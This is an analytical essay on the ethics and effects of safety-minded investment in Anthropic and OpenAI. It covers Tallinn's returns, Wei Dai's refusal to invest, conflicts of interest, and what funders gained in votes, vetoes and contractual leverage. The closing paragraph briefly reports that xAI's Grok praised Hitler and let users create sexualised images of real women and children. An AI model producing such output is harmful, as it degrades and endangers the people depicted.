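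### Spending the returns on safety

Tallinn's financial return has been very large. Forbes estimates that he invested about $60 million in Anthropic through his company, Metaplanet, and at the listing price of $83 a share his stake was worth about 260 times that. In 2024 the newspaper Äripäev had valued his entire fortune at only €474 million. Tallinn told the newspaper that later rounds had heavily diluted his stake, which Forbes now puts at 1.15% of Anthropic. Forbes's figures are estimates because his exact holding is not public.

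By the earlier calculation, such a return seems enough to justify investing. If someone invested $10 million and other investors would have supplied half of it anyway, Anthropic got an extra $5 million. At Tallinn's average rate of return, the investor got $2.6 billion for safety work. Even if a dollar does much more harm in an AI company than it does good in a charity, a ratio of 520 to 1 should make up for the difference.

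I don't think the comparison is quite fair, because it uses hindsight and because the harm may have grown along with the return. The shares are valuable because Anthropic became one of the leading companies in the field. If early investors made that even slightly more likely, they helped create a trillion-dollar competitor in a dangerous race, and $5 million is a poor measure of that contribution. This objection doesn't apply to an investor who was truly replaceable, so the case for the returns still depends partly on *r*.

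An investor who only wanted to profit from AI could also have bought existing shares in listed chip makers. The money would have gone to the shares' previous owners and given AI developers no new capital. Few such investments would have returned 260 times their cost, but an investor in 2021 could not have known that an investment in Anthropic would.

The money has also been slow to arrive. Shareholders in a private company can't easily sell, and Tallinn conceded in 2025 that this was a big constraint on his giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which he makes many of his grants, gave $16 million in 2022 and $41 million in 2024, and he said those figures left out about half of his philanthropy. His giving also depended partly on cryptocurrency prices. Some insiders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, sold shares before the listing in organised sales in June 2025 and April 2026,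 Sloan reports. It isn't publicly known whether Tallinn has sold any, and he declined to comment when CNBC asked about his stake, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Estoński miliarder przewidział potęgę Anthropic. Teraz może zostać jednym z największych wygranych*.

The listing has not yet freed most of the money. Existing shareholders accepted a lock-up, which bars most of them from selling for up to 180 days, and the founders and anyone with more than 0.5% of the company for up to 365 days. Some shares can be sold sooner. If Forbes is right about the size of Tallinn's holding, he may have to wait until November 2027 to sell all of it, and the price can move a lot in the meantime. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, which made his holding worth around $18 billion, but a week later they traded just below $83, according to Bourgi, in *Elon Musk didn’t sell a single share in SpaceX’s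 record $85.7B IPO*.

Waiting for investment proceeds before giving is especially awkward for someone with Tallinn's beliefs. In 2018 he said that the human economy might well not survive the arrival of human-level AI, and that there was no point in having the most money at the moment it became meaningless. He concluded that he should give faster. By 2025 he accepted that investing in startups and giving away the proceeds does not work well if that moment is very close.

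Tallinn's best argument for holding AI shares is that they work as a hedge. If AI progresses slowly, the shares do badly but the world has more time, and if it progresses quickly, he has more money just when safety work needs it. But the same events make other donors rich too. Anthropic's seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Those pledges are revocable, and much of the money may go to global health or other causes. But if even a tenth of it went to AI safety, that would be more than $11 billion, and Tallinn's next grant would matter less than it would have in 2021.

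Charities may also be unable to absorb so much money quickly. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, made more than $140 million of grants for technical AI safety research in 2025, up from $40 million the year before, and had three people to assess them. Julian Hazell, who works there, thinks the grants did about as much good per dollar as before. That suggests there were still plenty of good projects and too few people to find them. New donors could fix that shortage in time, though perhaps not in the year or two after the lock-ups end.

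Tallinn also can't give away his gains while continuing to displace indifferent investors, because he would have to give up his shares. If he sells them, the buyers will mostly be ordinary investors, the people he set out to displace. If he donates them, the charity will have to sell them before it can pay salaries.

### Whether the gains bias the giver

Moskovitz was donating large sums from his Facebook fortune long before Anthropic existed. *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) reports that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, have given away more than $4 billion, including over $600 million in 2025. That year they also moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle, according to Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site that is not very reliable. If the nonprofit has kept the shares, they are probably worth several times as much now.

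A transfer like this stops the donors from getting personally richer when Anthropic does well, but they still have a conflict of interest because Anthropic's success gives them more money for their charitable work. Someone in that position has a motive to believe that the company is behaving responsibly. They may also prefer to fund technical research, which AI companies welcome, over campaigns to stop those companies from building more powerful systems. The bias may be unconscious, and the donor could defend each grant on its merits.

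The recipients face a similar problem. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that Coefficient Giving, Moskovitz and Tuna's main channel for grants, is also a favourite of Anthropic's executives. If Anthropic's founders and staff become its main donors, many of the groups that scrutinise the company will depend on people who made their money from it, and on Anthropic's share price. Safety groups learned the danger of relying on one source of money when Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022 and some of them had to return grants. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* cites the reassurance that nobody could reclaim donations of honestly earned Anthropic shares, even if the whole industry failed. That deals with the legal risk, but a group that had hired staff expecting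 further grants would still be in trouble.

Tallinn's conduct is evidence against a strong bias. Two years after leading Anthropic's Series A, he publicly criticised the company and called for a limit on computing power that would have restricted its business. But his shares were worth far less then, and he had no easy way to sell them. His grants after the lock-up ends will be a better test, especially if he funds campaigns that could reduce the value of his remaining shares.

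## The case for refusing to invest

Anthropic also invited Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for early work on digital currency, to invest in its first funding round. He declined, and explained why in a 2025 online discussion of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal to spread ownership of AI companies around the world. He did not want to signal approval of Anthropic or take part in something that he thought would raise the risk of human extinction. He also worried that owning shares would bias him in the company's favour. These reasons would apply even if Tallinn is right that venture capitalists would have supplied the whole sum.

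### Dai's reasons

If Dai had invested, people who knew his views might have concluded that he thought another AI company would be good for safety and that he trusted Anthropic's leaders to be careful enough. He believed neither. Anthropic had invited a number of people from communities worried about AI to invest, and Dai suspected that it wanted their implicit endorsement.

Dai considered a kinder explanation, that Anthropic wanted such people to hold it to account. But as he remembered the offer, he would have invested through a special-purpose vehicle, a company that pools several investors' money and holds their shares as one block. Its manager, who was not known for worrying about AI risk, would have cast all the votes. Anthropic told him that startups commonly do this. Dai thought that was true, but he pointed out that a manager can instead let each investor direct their own portion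 of the votes. Tallinn, who led the round, could argue for a director he trusted, but Dai would have had a share of the profits and no vote, so he gave up little influence by refusing.

His objection to taking part is moral. Many people would refuse to sell a gun to someone they expected to misuse it, even if the shop next door would make the sale, because they think they are responsible for their own actions. Someone who judges actions only by their results will find this unconvincing, especially if the profit could pay for something good.

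By 2019, Dai had formed his view of Amodei's ideas about safety from a private document Amodei had written about the importance of computing power. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, an essay that admits it is not a balanced analysis, offers public evidence for similar doubts. It quotes a book by the journalist Karen Hao, according to which Amodei wanted to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer at once, while some colleagues favoured a more gradual approach. Amodei reasoned that OpenAI should get ahead of less careful competitors and then delay release while it made the model safe. That is a serious argument, but someone who thought larger models were themselves the danger had reason to distrust him well before Anthropic existed.

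The third reason was the conflict of interest. At Tallinn's average return, a $100,000 investment in Anthropic would have been worth about $26 million at the listing price. Few people could think impartially about a law that might halve that sum. Refusing also made Dai more believable. When he described his decision, another participant asked for proof that he had declined because of the danger rather than an expected poor return, and said such proof would make them take his claims more seriously in general.

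Someone later asked Dai whether he regretted the decision, given how much good he could have done with 350 times the money. He said he did not, partly because he struggles to find people or projects he is confident won't do more harm than good. He gave the example of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's research group. Dai thought it should campaign for a pause back when it was trying to build a safe AI itself. It now does, but he worries that it is too sure that AI will turn against people and neglects other dangers. He also thinks his own past attempts to direct resources to others may have done more harm than good overall. If he is right, a large return is worth much less than it looks, but a donor who trusts existing safety groups more than Dai does has no reason to share his conclusion.

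### Endorsement and recruitment

Hoffman argued in 2017 that OpenAI wanted Open Philanthropy's endorsement more than its money. A participant in the discussion of Bostrom's proposal made a similar argument about Anthropic. They wrote that most of the company's early talent worked there because safety-minded people seemed to endorse it, and that "that endorsement is the basis of a very large fraction of Anthropic's valuation".

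A new AI company needs a small number of very good researchers, and some of the best candidates for Anthropic feared the technology and had to decide whether joining would reduce the danger or add to it. Investment from people whose judgment they respected was a reason to think it would reduce the danger. A venture fund could have invested as much as Tallinn did, but that would not have reassured those candidates. So if the money was replaceable, the endorsement was a larger part of what a safety-minded investor contributed.

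Some evidence supports this. According to the essay on Anthropic's researchers, prominent people in the safety community recommended in 2021 that engineers apply to the company, while allied billionaires invested in it. Tallinn thinks it plausible that pointing to like-minded investors helped the company recruit at first, though he is not sure. One forum user, who had kept spreadsheets, estimated that Anthropic employed about 55% of the safety researchers in the effective altruism movement, weighted by talent. Another user was sceptical, and the figure depends on how one weighs talent.

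Even if the estimate is right, it does not show why those people joined. Anthropic's founders had led well-known research at OpenAI, and many early recruits could have judged them by knowing them personally or reading their papers. The career advice may also have mattered more than the list of shareholders. The claim about a "very large fraction" of the company's value therefore goes well beyond the evidence, but a smaller effect is quite likely.

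Whether such an effect was harmful depends on what the recruits would have done otherwise. If they would have worked on safety at a nonprofit, the endorsement moved them into a company that trains frontier models. If they would have stayed at OpenAI, it moved them to a developer that was probably more careful. If a recruit went on to do useful safety research at Anthropic, that might count in the investors' favour.

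Dai's refusal withheld his endorsement but probably did little to warn anyone. He thinks he first mentioned it publicly in 2023, two years after the round. He had formed his opinion from a private document and thought it would be bad manners to discuss it openly. Engineers deciding in 2021 whether to join Anthropic could see who had invested, but not who had declined or why.

### Whether shareholders keep quiet

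The participant who made the recruitment argument also wrote that investors can't speak freely, because companies expect shareholders not to criticise them and will at the very least exclude critics from later funding rounds. An investor who values access therefore puts off warning the public, and eventually says less about the danger than outsiders do despite knowing more. Investors may also face social pressure from the company, and they risk their own money if they campaign for regulation.

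Tallinn is a counterexample, since he held Anthropic shares when he criticised the company in 2023. But he had led the first round and was already rich, so he had less to fear from offending the founders than someone with a small stake would. He also softened the criticism with praise, and he declined to tell Semafor what he and Amodei had discussed before the company started. It isn't publicly known whether his remarks kept him out of later rounds.

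Dustin Moskovitz's case fits the silence argument better. He believed that Anthropic had a policy of not meaningfully advancing the frontier, meaning it would not release models clearly more capable than its competitors' best. The writer Gwern had the same impression from a long conversation with Amodei in October 2022. The public learned of this around the release of Claude 3 in 2024, when people were arguing about whether the new model broke such a promise. Gwern described his conversation only after seeing that Moskovitz was willing to discuss the subject. Some Anthropic employees later said that staying behind the frontier had been a rough priority and never an explicit commitment.

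The investors may have misunderstood Amodei, or he may have been unclear or changed his mind. In any case, outsiders could not test an assurance that mattered to them, because those who had heard it kept it private. Moskovitz may have stayed silent out of ordinary discretion about private conversations rather than loyalty to an investment. Dai owned no shares and still kept quiet about Amodei's document. If discretion was the cause, refusing to invest removes only part of the problem, since anyone who wants founders to confide in them has a reason to be discreet.

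Employees depend on a company more than most investors do, but some of Anthropic's have spoken frankly in public. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 with a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, two current employees publicly confirmed some of what he said (Fortune, 2026). One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

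This counts against the simple claim that people with a stake in Anthropic can't speak. But Anthropic has always said that AI is dangerous, so an employee who says so is partly repeating the company's position. One critic distinguishes such warnings from calls for governments to stop every developer, including one's own employer, and thinks those calls are conspicuously rare. Tallinn's call for a limit on computing power comes close to one. Hubinger's warning does not go that far, but it admits that the company has no plan, which is more than a general remark about risk.

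Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he left. Fortune (2026) argued in a separate article that this protected his warning from the charge that he stood to profit. Dai has the same protection, but Coxon's warning also drew on experience inside the company. An investor could try to have both by selling or giving away their shares before speaking, though for most of Anthropic's history shareholders had few chances to sell.

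### Publishing the concerns first

One critic suggested a compromise to Tallinn. If he expected a startup to do more harm than good but planned to invest because others would fund it anyway, he could publish his concerns first. Engineers thinking of applying would then know what to watch for, and the published concerns might help outsiders hold the executives to account.

Publishing the list before the deal is attractive because the investor does not yet have shares to protect or a position inside the company to lose. Later pressure to keep quiet about the dangers on the list matters less, because they are already public. Moskovitz could have used such a list to record his understanding that Anthropic would stay behind the frontier. Anthropic would then have had to confirm it, correct it or let people draw their own conclusions.

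It would also test what the founders want. If they only need money, a list of worries should not bother them much. If they want an endorsement, they may well turn the investor away, and the investor will have learned something important but will get no shares. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to profit or gain influence, because the founders with the most to hide are the most likely to refuse. Some concerns will also rest on confidential information, as Dai's did, and an investor can't foresee every danger that will matter five years later.

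Another participant in the discussion with Dai suggested a weaker option, investing and then saying publicly that the investment was not an endorsement. The statement would help people who read it, but a job candidate may hear only that Tallinn invested. Making the disclaimer after the deal also exposes the investor to all the pressures described in the silence argument.

Tallinn agreed that people could reasonably take an investment as approval. He said this had made him hesitate in 2021, when he discussed it with Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. He did not say whether he would publish his concerns in future, but he could not recall worrying that a startup outside AI might do more harm than good. The proposal would therefore apply to only a few of his investments and add little work for him.

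### One investor's choice or a shared policy

Tallinn's main reply to those who favor refusing is that he can't see that the world would be better if he had declined to invest. Declining would also have ended whatever willingness the founders had to listen to him. One of his critics conceded that if the safety community had united in refusing, it would have alienated the founders and lost any influence over their work. The critic still thought that people worried about AI should have coordinated to prevent another developer from getting started.

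Tallinn admits that he doesn't know whether his money has done more good than harm. Dai is just as uncertain about where money does good, but he thinks an investment like this must be clearly beneficial to be justified, whereas Tallinn wants a reason to think that refusing would have been better. Much of their disagreement is therefore about what to do when nobody can tell whether investing helps.

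They also disagree about whose choice to assess. Suppose ten respected people are invited to invest, and a hesitant engineer will join the company if at least five of them accept. If all ten accept, she joins, and each investor can truthfully say that she would have joined without them, because the other nine were enough. But if all ten had refused, she would have stayed away. So no single investment changed her decision, but the policy of investing that the ten people shared did.

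Tallinn, who accepts that he should choose as if for a group, counted Dai among the people facing a similar choice. Dai disagreed, even though the idea would have helped his case. He thinks people differ so much in their attitudes to risk, their ethics and their opinions of one another that one person's decision is weak evidence of what anyone else will do, so his own refusal would not make Moskovitz more likely to refuse. Another participant added that someone who declines because they believe in choosing for the whole group will affect only people who share that belief, and everyone else will invest as before. A third thought that similarity comes in degrees, so a decision might count as a choice for others to the extent that they reason alike.

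If Dai is right, his worry about signalling approval weakens. One refusal among ten would not have changed the engineer's mind, and most investors never asked what Dai was doing. His refusal would matter as a signal only if people gave his name special weight or enough others had already refused. His other two reasons are unaffected, because he can avoid taking part and avoid a conflict of interest whatever others do.

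The ten people in the example could talk to each other, though, instead of relying on a theory about how their minds resemble one another. In 2021 the safety-minded people who might invest in Anthropic were few, and many of them knew each other. Refusing individually made no difference, but an agreement to refuse, or to invest only if the company put its promises in writing, would have. Such an agreement would have been hard to keep, since anyone who broke it could have bought shares that later rose enormously in value.

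When Coxon left, he similarly asked AI researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. A single researcher who resigns is probably replaceable too, but a laboratory would struggle to replace most of its researchers at once.

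## What funders got for their money: votes, vetoes and access

Refusing to invest means giving up whatever influence the money would have bought. The record of the large funders of OpenAI and Anthropic, while both companies were private, gives some idea of how much influence that was.

| Funder and company | Date | Sum | Right obtained | Known effect on a safety decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, OpenAI | From 2015 | $38 million | Co-chair of the board until 2018; no shares | None on record |
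| Open Philanthropy, OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million | A board seat; no shares | Said to have made room for safety concerns; no decision named |
| Microsoft, OpenAI | From 2019 | $13.75 billion by January 2025 | A share of profits, use of the technology, exclusive cloud contract; observer seat 2023–24 | None on record |
| Jaan Tallinn, Anthropic | 2021 | Part of a $124 million round | Shares; a director he recommended joined the board | None on record |
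| FTX, Anthropic | 2022 | $500 million | Non-voting shares | None |
| Amazon, Anthropic | From 2023 | $13 billion, with up to $20 billion more promised | Non-voting shares, convertible notes, cloud contracts | None on record |
| Google, Anthropic | From 2023 | $2.55 billion by January 2025, and much more since | Non-voting shares, convertible notes, cloud contracts | None on record |

The last column may understate funders' influence. Directors and partners sign confidentiality agreements, and a funder who privately talks a founder out of a bad idea leaves no record. But if a funder had formally blocked a model's release, many employees and investors would have been angry, and someone would probably have mentioned it by now.

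### FTX's shares and who ended up with them

Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX group invested $500 million in Anthropic, by far the largest early investment by people who said they worried about AI. Its shares carried no votes. Bankman-Fried could still have tried to persuade the founders, as any large investor can, but he had little time before FTX collapsed in November 2022, a few months after the investment.

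The lawyers who took over FTX had to raise as much as they could for its creditors. In 2024 they sold the Anthropic shares in two batches for a little over $1.3 billion in total. The largest buyer in the first batch was a fund belonging to Mubadala, an investment company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. The fund paid about $500 million.

If FTX's shares had carried ordinary votes, those votes could have gone to the same buyers. The votes of a safety-minded investor who dies, divorces or goes bankrupt may pass to someone with quite different views, and FTX shows how quickly this can happen. Non-voting shares avoid that danger, but they also give the original investor no vote.

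### What the cloud companies' contracts grant

Amazon and Google have put far more into Anthropic than FTX did. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amazon invested $4 billion in 2023, $4 billion in 2024 and $5 billion in 2026. Much of this money bought convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares. After the listing, Amazon held 14.7% of Anthropic and Google held 13.7%, all in non-voting shares.

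Amazon would have owned 23.8% of Anthropic if it had converted all its notes, but it "has elected not to waive" a cap on its ownership, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. The wording suggests that Amazon chose the smaller holding. One plausible reason is competition law, since regulators in several countries have asked whether the big technology companies are acquiring AI developers by stealth.

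The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships. Its report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), is the best public account of what such contracts contain, although the FTC blacked out many details and often didn't identify the company it was describing.

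FTC staff found that at least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one entitled the cloud company to advance notice of important decisions. Some cloud companies could see the developer's model specifications and its training and testing methods. One received weekly revenue figures. At least one partnership also let engineers work inside the other company, and one respondent called these engineers the main way of transferring technical knowledge. A philanthropist with a board seat would learn much less than these cloud companies about how a model works.

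One contract in effect prevented the developer from releasing a new model on its own service before releasing it on its partner's cloud. This gave the partner, an investor, power only over where the model appeared first. Still, the clause shows that a developer will accept a condition on releasing a model if the partner matters enough to it. A funder with similar bargaining power might ask for an outside safety test before release, though a test is harder to define in a contract than a release date.

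Microsoft had the broadest rights of the three investors. OpenAI made it the exclusive cloud provider in 2019, and by January 2025 Microsoft had put in $13.75 billion in return for a share of profits reportedly capped at $92 billion. Microsoft could also use OpenAI's technology, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". A funder that can carry on without the company is very strongly placed in any argument with its board, as OpenAI's directors found when they dismissed Altman that month.

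Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board at the time. Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft director, had served on both boards for more than three years but left OpenAI's in March 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest. After Altman's return, Microsoft got an observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024 while competition regulators were examining the partnership. OpenAI promised to hold regular meetings with its main partners instead, and Microsoft said it would still receive information. So Microsoft lost little by leaving, which suggests the seat had added little to the rights it already had under its contracts.

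Microsoft and OpenAI set up one joint body for safety, a deployment safety board that was supposed to review major releases. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, on some Bing search users in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it to the New York Times. In this case the funder was less cautious than the company it funded.

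### Elon Musk's attempts to control OpenAI

Musk tried harder than any other funder to turn money into control. He helped found OpenAI in 2015, largely because he feared that Google would develop advanced AI first and handle it carelessly. He co-chaired the board with Altman and gave $38 million in the early years.

By 2017 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that a nonprofit could not raise enough for the computing power they needed, and they discussed adding a for-profit company. OpenAI says that Musk wanted to own most of it, control its board at first and be its chief executive. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that he had his family office register a company to serve as the for-profit version. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of the other founders, objected that the plan could give him absolute control over the technology. By OpenAI's account,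 Musk held back money during the negotiations, and Hoffman covered salaries and running costs instead.

That episode was a small test of how easily a funder could be replaced. OpenAI was short of money and Musk was willing to stop paying, but one other rich man was enough to defeat the threat. Musk then proposed that Tesla, his car company, absorb OpenAI. The others refused that too, and he left the board in February 2018. OpenAI created its for-profit company the following year without him.

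Musk might have been a bad person to put in charge, so his colleagues' refusal does not show that OpenAI would have rejected a more modest request. He could have asked for a veto over creating a for-profit company, or attached written conditions to his gifts. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers later argued his donations had come with no commitment to remain a nonprofit.

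Musk founded xAI, a competitor to OpenAI, in 2023. In February 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, claiming they had stolen a charity by turning it into a business. He dropped that case in June and filed a new one in federal court in August.

In February 2025, with the lawsuit under way, a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The board unanimously rejected the offer within days. Musk could not then appeal to shareholders, as a bidder for an ordinary company can, because a nonprofit has none. OpenAI was planning a restructuring in which the nonprofit would exchange some of its control for shares in the business, and the public bid may have made it harder to argue that the nonprofit's interest was worth much less than $97.4 billion.

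The lawsuit went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Musk told the court, "I gave them free funding to create a startup." He wanted it to remove Altman and Brockman, undo the restructuring and make the defendants pay OpenAI's nonprofit a sum that news organisations put at $130 billion to $150 billion.

Musk lost on 18 May because he had sued too late. California law allows three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, and the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that both periods had run out. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted it at once and dismissed the claims, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports that Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit,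 the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact.

The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a donor's trust. Musk testified that he had waited to sue because he believed Altman's reassurances. OpenAI replied that he had known about the for-profit plans since 2017 and had pushed for a for-profit himself, and its lawyer called the lawsuit an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Both explanations may be partly true. Either way, the time limits on suing are a problem for any funder who relies on a good relationship with the founders, because such a funder will usually give them the benefit of the doubt for a few years, and Musk had only that long to sue.

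### Dilution, and why a veto can outlast it

An investor who buys a large stake early has a different problem, since the stake will shrink. Suppose an investor owns 15% of a company, which then raises money four times. Each time it issues new shares that make up 15% of the enlarged total, and the investor buys none of them. After each round the investor has 85% of the percentage they had before, so the final stake is

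15% × 0.85⁴ ≈ 7.8%.

If the company started with 100 shares, the investor still has its original 15, having sold none, but there are now about 192 in total. Those 15 shares may be worth much more than before, so an investor who only wants to make money may be delighted. For an investor who wanted votes, the result is a loss, because its share of the votes has fallen by nearly half.

The investor could avoid dilution by buying 15% of the new shares in every round. Many investors negotiate a right to do this, but it gets expensive. In Anthropic's $65 billion round of May 2026, keeping a 15% stake would have cost $9.75 billion, more than most philanthropists have.

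A veto need not weaken as the investor's stake shrinks. Suppose the contract says that the company can't be sold without the investor's consent as long as the investor keeps at least half of their original shares. After four rounds, the investor in the example still has all 15 shares and the full veto, even though their stake has fallen from 15% to 7.8%. If the contract had instead required them to hold at least 10% of the company, they would have lost the veto in the third round, when their stake fell to 9.2%. For a funder who can't afford to keep buying shares, the wording of that condition may matter more than the size of the initial investment.

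Later investors will often try to remove such a veto. They can offer money only if the holder gives it up, and a holder who refuses may be blamed for depriving the company of funds. If the veto belongs to a whole class of shares, newcomers who buy into the class may outvote the original investors. Many vetoes also end when a company goes public, because the special shares that carry them usually convert to ordinary shares.

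Microsoft's strong contractual position gave it leverage over OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent, even though recent funding rounds had reduced Microsoft's stake in the for-profit company to about 27%, from the roughly 32.5% it would otherwise have held. In the deal they announced that October, OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft secured rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032.

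Microsoft also won a change in who decides when OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work better than people. Some of Microsoft's rights depended on when AGI was declared, and OpenAI's board had been able to declare it alone. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration. Microsoft used its bargaining power to protect its access, and this reduced the discretion of a nonprofit's board.

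Even shares without ordinary votes can carry a small veto. Under Delaware law, a class of shareholders generally gets a separate vote on a charter amendment that would harm the rights of that class in particular. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its listing, therefore says that its non-voting shares have no votes "except as otherwise required by law". Amazon and Google together hold 65.5% of that class, enough to block such an amendment if they vote together. This veto protects their own shares but gives them no say over Anthropic's models.

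Founders can easily refuse a veto to an investor whose money is replaceable. They also have good reason to refuse a veto over releases in particular, since it would make the company less attractive to every later investor and could let one obstinate person ruin the business. Refusing is harder when they are running out of money or when the funder has something that others can't supply. OpenAI may have been in that position over computing power in 2017, which is partly why it turned to Microsoft.

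### Leverage that is not a vote

Frontier developers need enormous amounts of computing power, so a supplier can pressure them through the next contract even if it owns no shares. Until 2025 Microsoft was especially well placed to do this because OpenAI depended on it so heavily. Anthropic has spread its purchases more widely. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal summary of its commitments to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. A threat from one of these suppliers would hurt, but Anthropic could shift some of its work to the others.

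The contracts can push Anthropic to release a model despite safety concerns, even if no funder makes a threat or wants that result. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets, while Amazon's money depends on milestones. The revenue targets are blacked out in the published versions. But if Anthropic held back a profitable model for six months because of a safety concern, its revenue would fall, and it might lose some of the funding as well.

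Broadcom, a chip company, has a similar arrangement. It has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of cash rent for chips. The notes normally carry 9% interest, but those issued during what the contract calls a breach period carry 13%. If Anthropic issued the full amount at the higher rate, the extra interest would be almost $1.7 billion in the first year. A lender who cared about safety could in principle attach a similar penalty to a skipped safety test. None of the published terms that Rijo describes does this, but some passages are blacked out, so we can't be certain.

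Amazon, Google and Microsoft also have leverage as distributors. Businesses often reach AI models through these companies' clouds, and the companies could decline to offer a model they considered unsafe. The developer could still sell it directly, but would lose some large customers that prefer to buy through their existing cloud provider. There is no public example of a major cloud company refusing to offer an Anthropic or OpenAI model because of catastrophic risk. In the contract terms that the FTC found, cloud companies instead sought access to the newest models at least as early as anyone else.

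Threatening to stay out of the next funding round is probably the weakest of these levers now. Six firms jointly led Anthropic's May 2026 round, and Anthropic (2026) named many other large investors, including Blackstone, Fidelity and Temasek. The round also included $15 billion that cloud companies had already promised. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, out of the $141 billion it had ever raised. It could have ignored any single investor's objections and taken its time to find another, which it was much less able to do in 2021.

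### Why commercial companies hold the best cards

The companies with the most leverage are mostly suppliers that invest partly to win customers. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft (Business Standard, 2025). One cloud company wrote in internal documents given to the FTC's investigators that it could resell the equipment or use it itself if its AI partner ran out of money. An investor with that protection can offer better terms than a philanthropist, who has no data centres that need customers.

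These companies would also lose a lot of money from any delay. Each $1 fall in Anthropic's share price costs Amazon about $1.9 billion on paper, by Asianet Newsable's calculation, not counting any lost cloud revenue. Amazon's managers would have to explain to shareholders why they had used the company's influence to slow down one of its best investments.

Cloud companies such as Amazon have some commercial reasons to care about safety. A model that leaks customers' data or helps hackers attack a bank would embarrass the cloud company that sold it. But Amazon would suffer only a small part of the harm from a worldwide catastrophe, and it can sell customers a better model more easily than protection from such an event. It therefore has more reason to prevent ordinary failures, which are common and easy to trace, than the rare disasters that worry Tallinn or Open Philanthropy.

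Competition law reinforces this. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all build their own models, so if one of them took a board seat at an AI developer and used it to hold the developer back, it might be accused of suppressing a competitor. Regulators have good reasons to discourage that, but as a result, the investors with enough power to demand caution are safest legally when they act as passive shareholders and ordinary suppliers.

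### Advisers and ethics boards in practice

People who can't buy power sometimes accept an advisory role. Google announced an external AI council on 26 March 2019, with eight members and four meetings planned for that year. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender people and immigration. Google cancelled the council on 4 April, before it had met.

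Google would have chosen what the members saw. They could have spoken publicly, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions, but they had no power to stop a product. They never gave any advice, so the episode provides little evidence about whether such advice works.

The ethics board at Axon, the maker of Taser stun guns, lasted much longer and knew more. Axon had followed the board's advice on facial recognition, and in 2022 asked it about a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. The board voted eight to four against the trial. A few weeks later, after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced a much larger plan to put such drones in schools, even though board members had pleaded with him not to.

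Nine of the twelve members resigned in protest. By then, Axon had paused the project amid heavy public criticism. The members could not veto the plan, but they had studied it and could describe it publicly, and Axon must have known that they might leave. This is probably the best example of advisers affecting a dangerous product. It depended on Axon telling them about the idea in advance, their willingness to resign together, and a plan that the public could easily understand. A decision to train a larger AI model is harder to explain, and confidentiality may prevent advisers from discussing it publicly.

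Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks, became an adviser to xAI when it launched in 2023. He took a salary of one dollar and no shares, which removed the financial conflict of interest that worried Wei Dai. The position gave him access to Musk and to a company that had just begun to write its safety policies, but no known power to delay a release.

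xAI's record since then has been poor. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and missed its own deadline for a final version that May. In July its chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler in public posts. A day later the company launched a new model, Grok 4, without the safety documentation that its main competitors usually publish. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised this, and Hendrycks replied that xAI had in fact tested the model for dangerous capabilities. The company published a report on Grok 4 and a final framework in August. Around the end of that year Grok let users make sexualised images of real women and of children, and several governments opened investigations.

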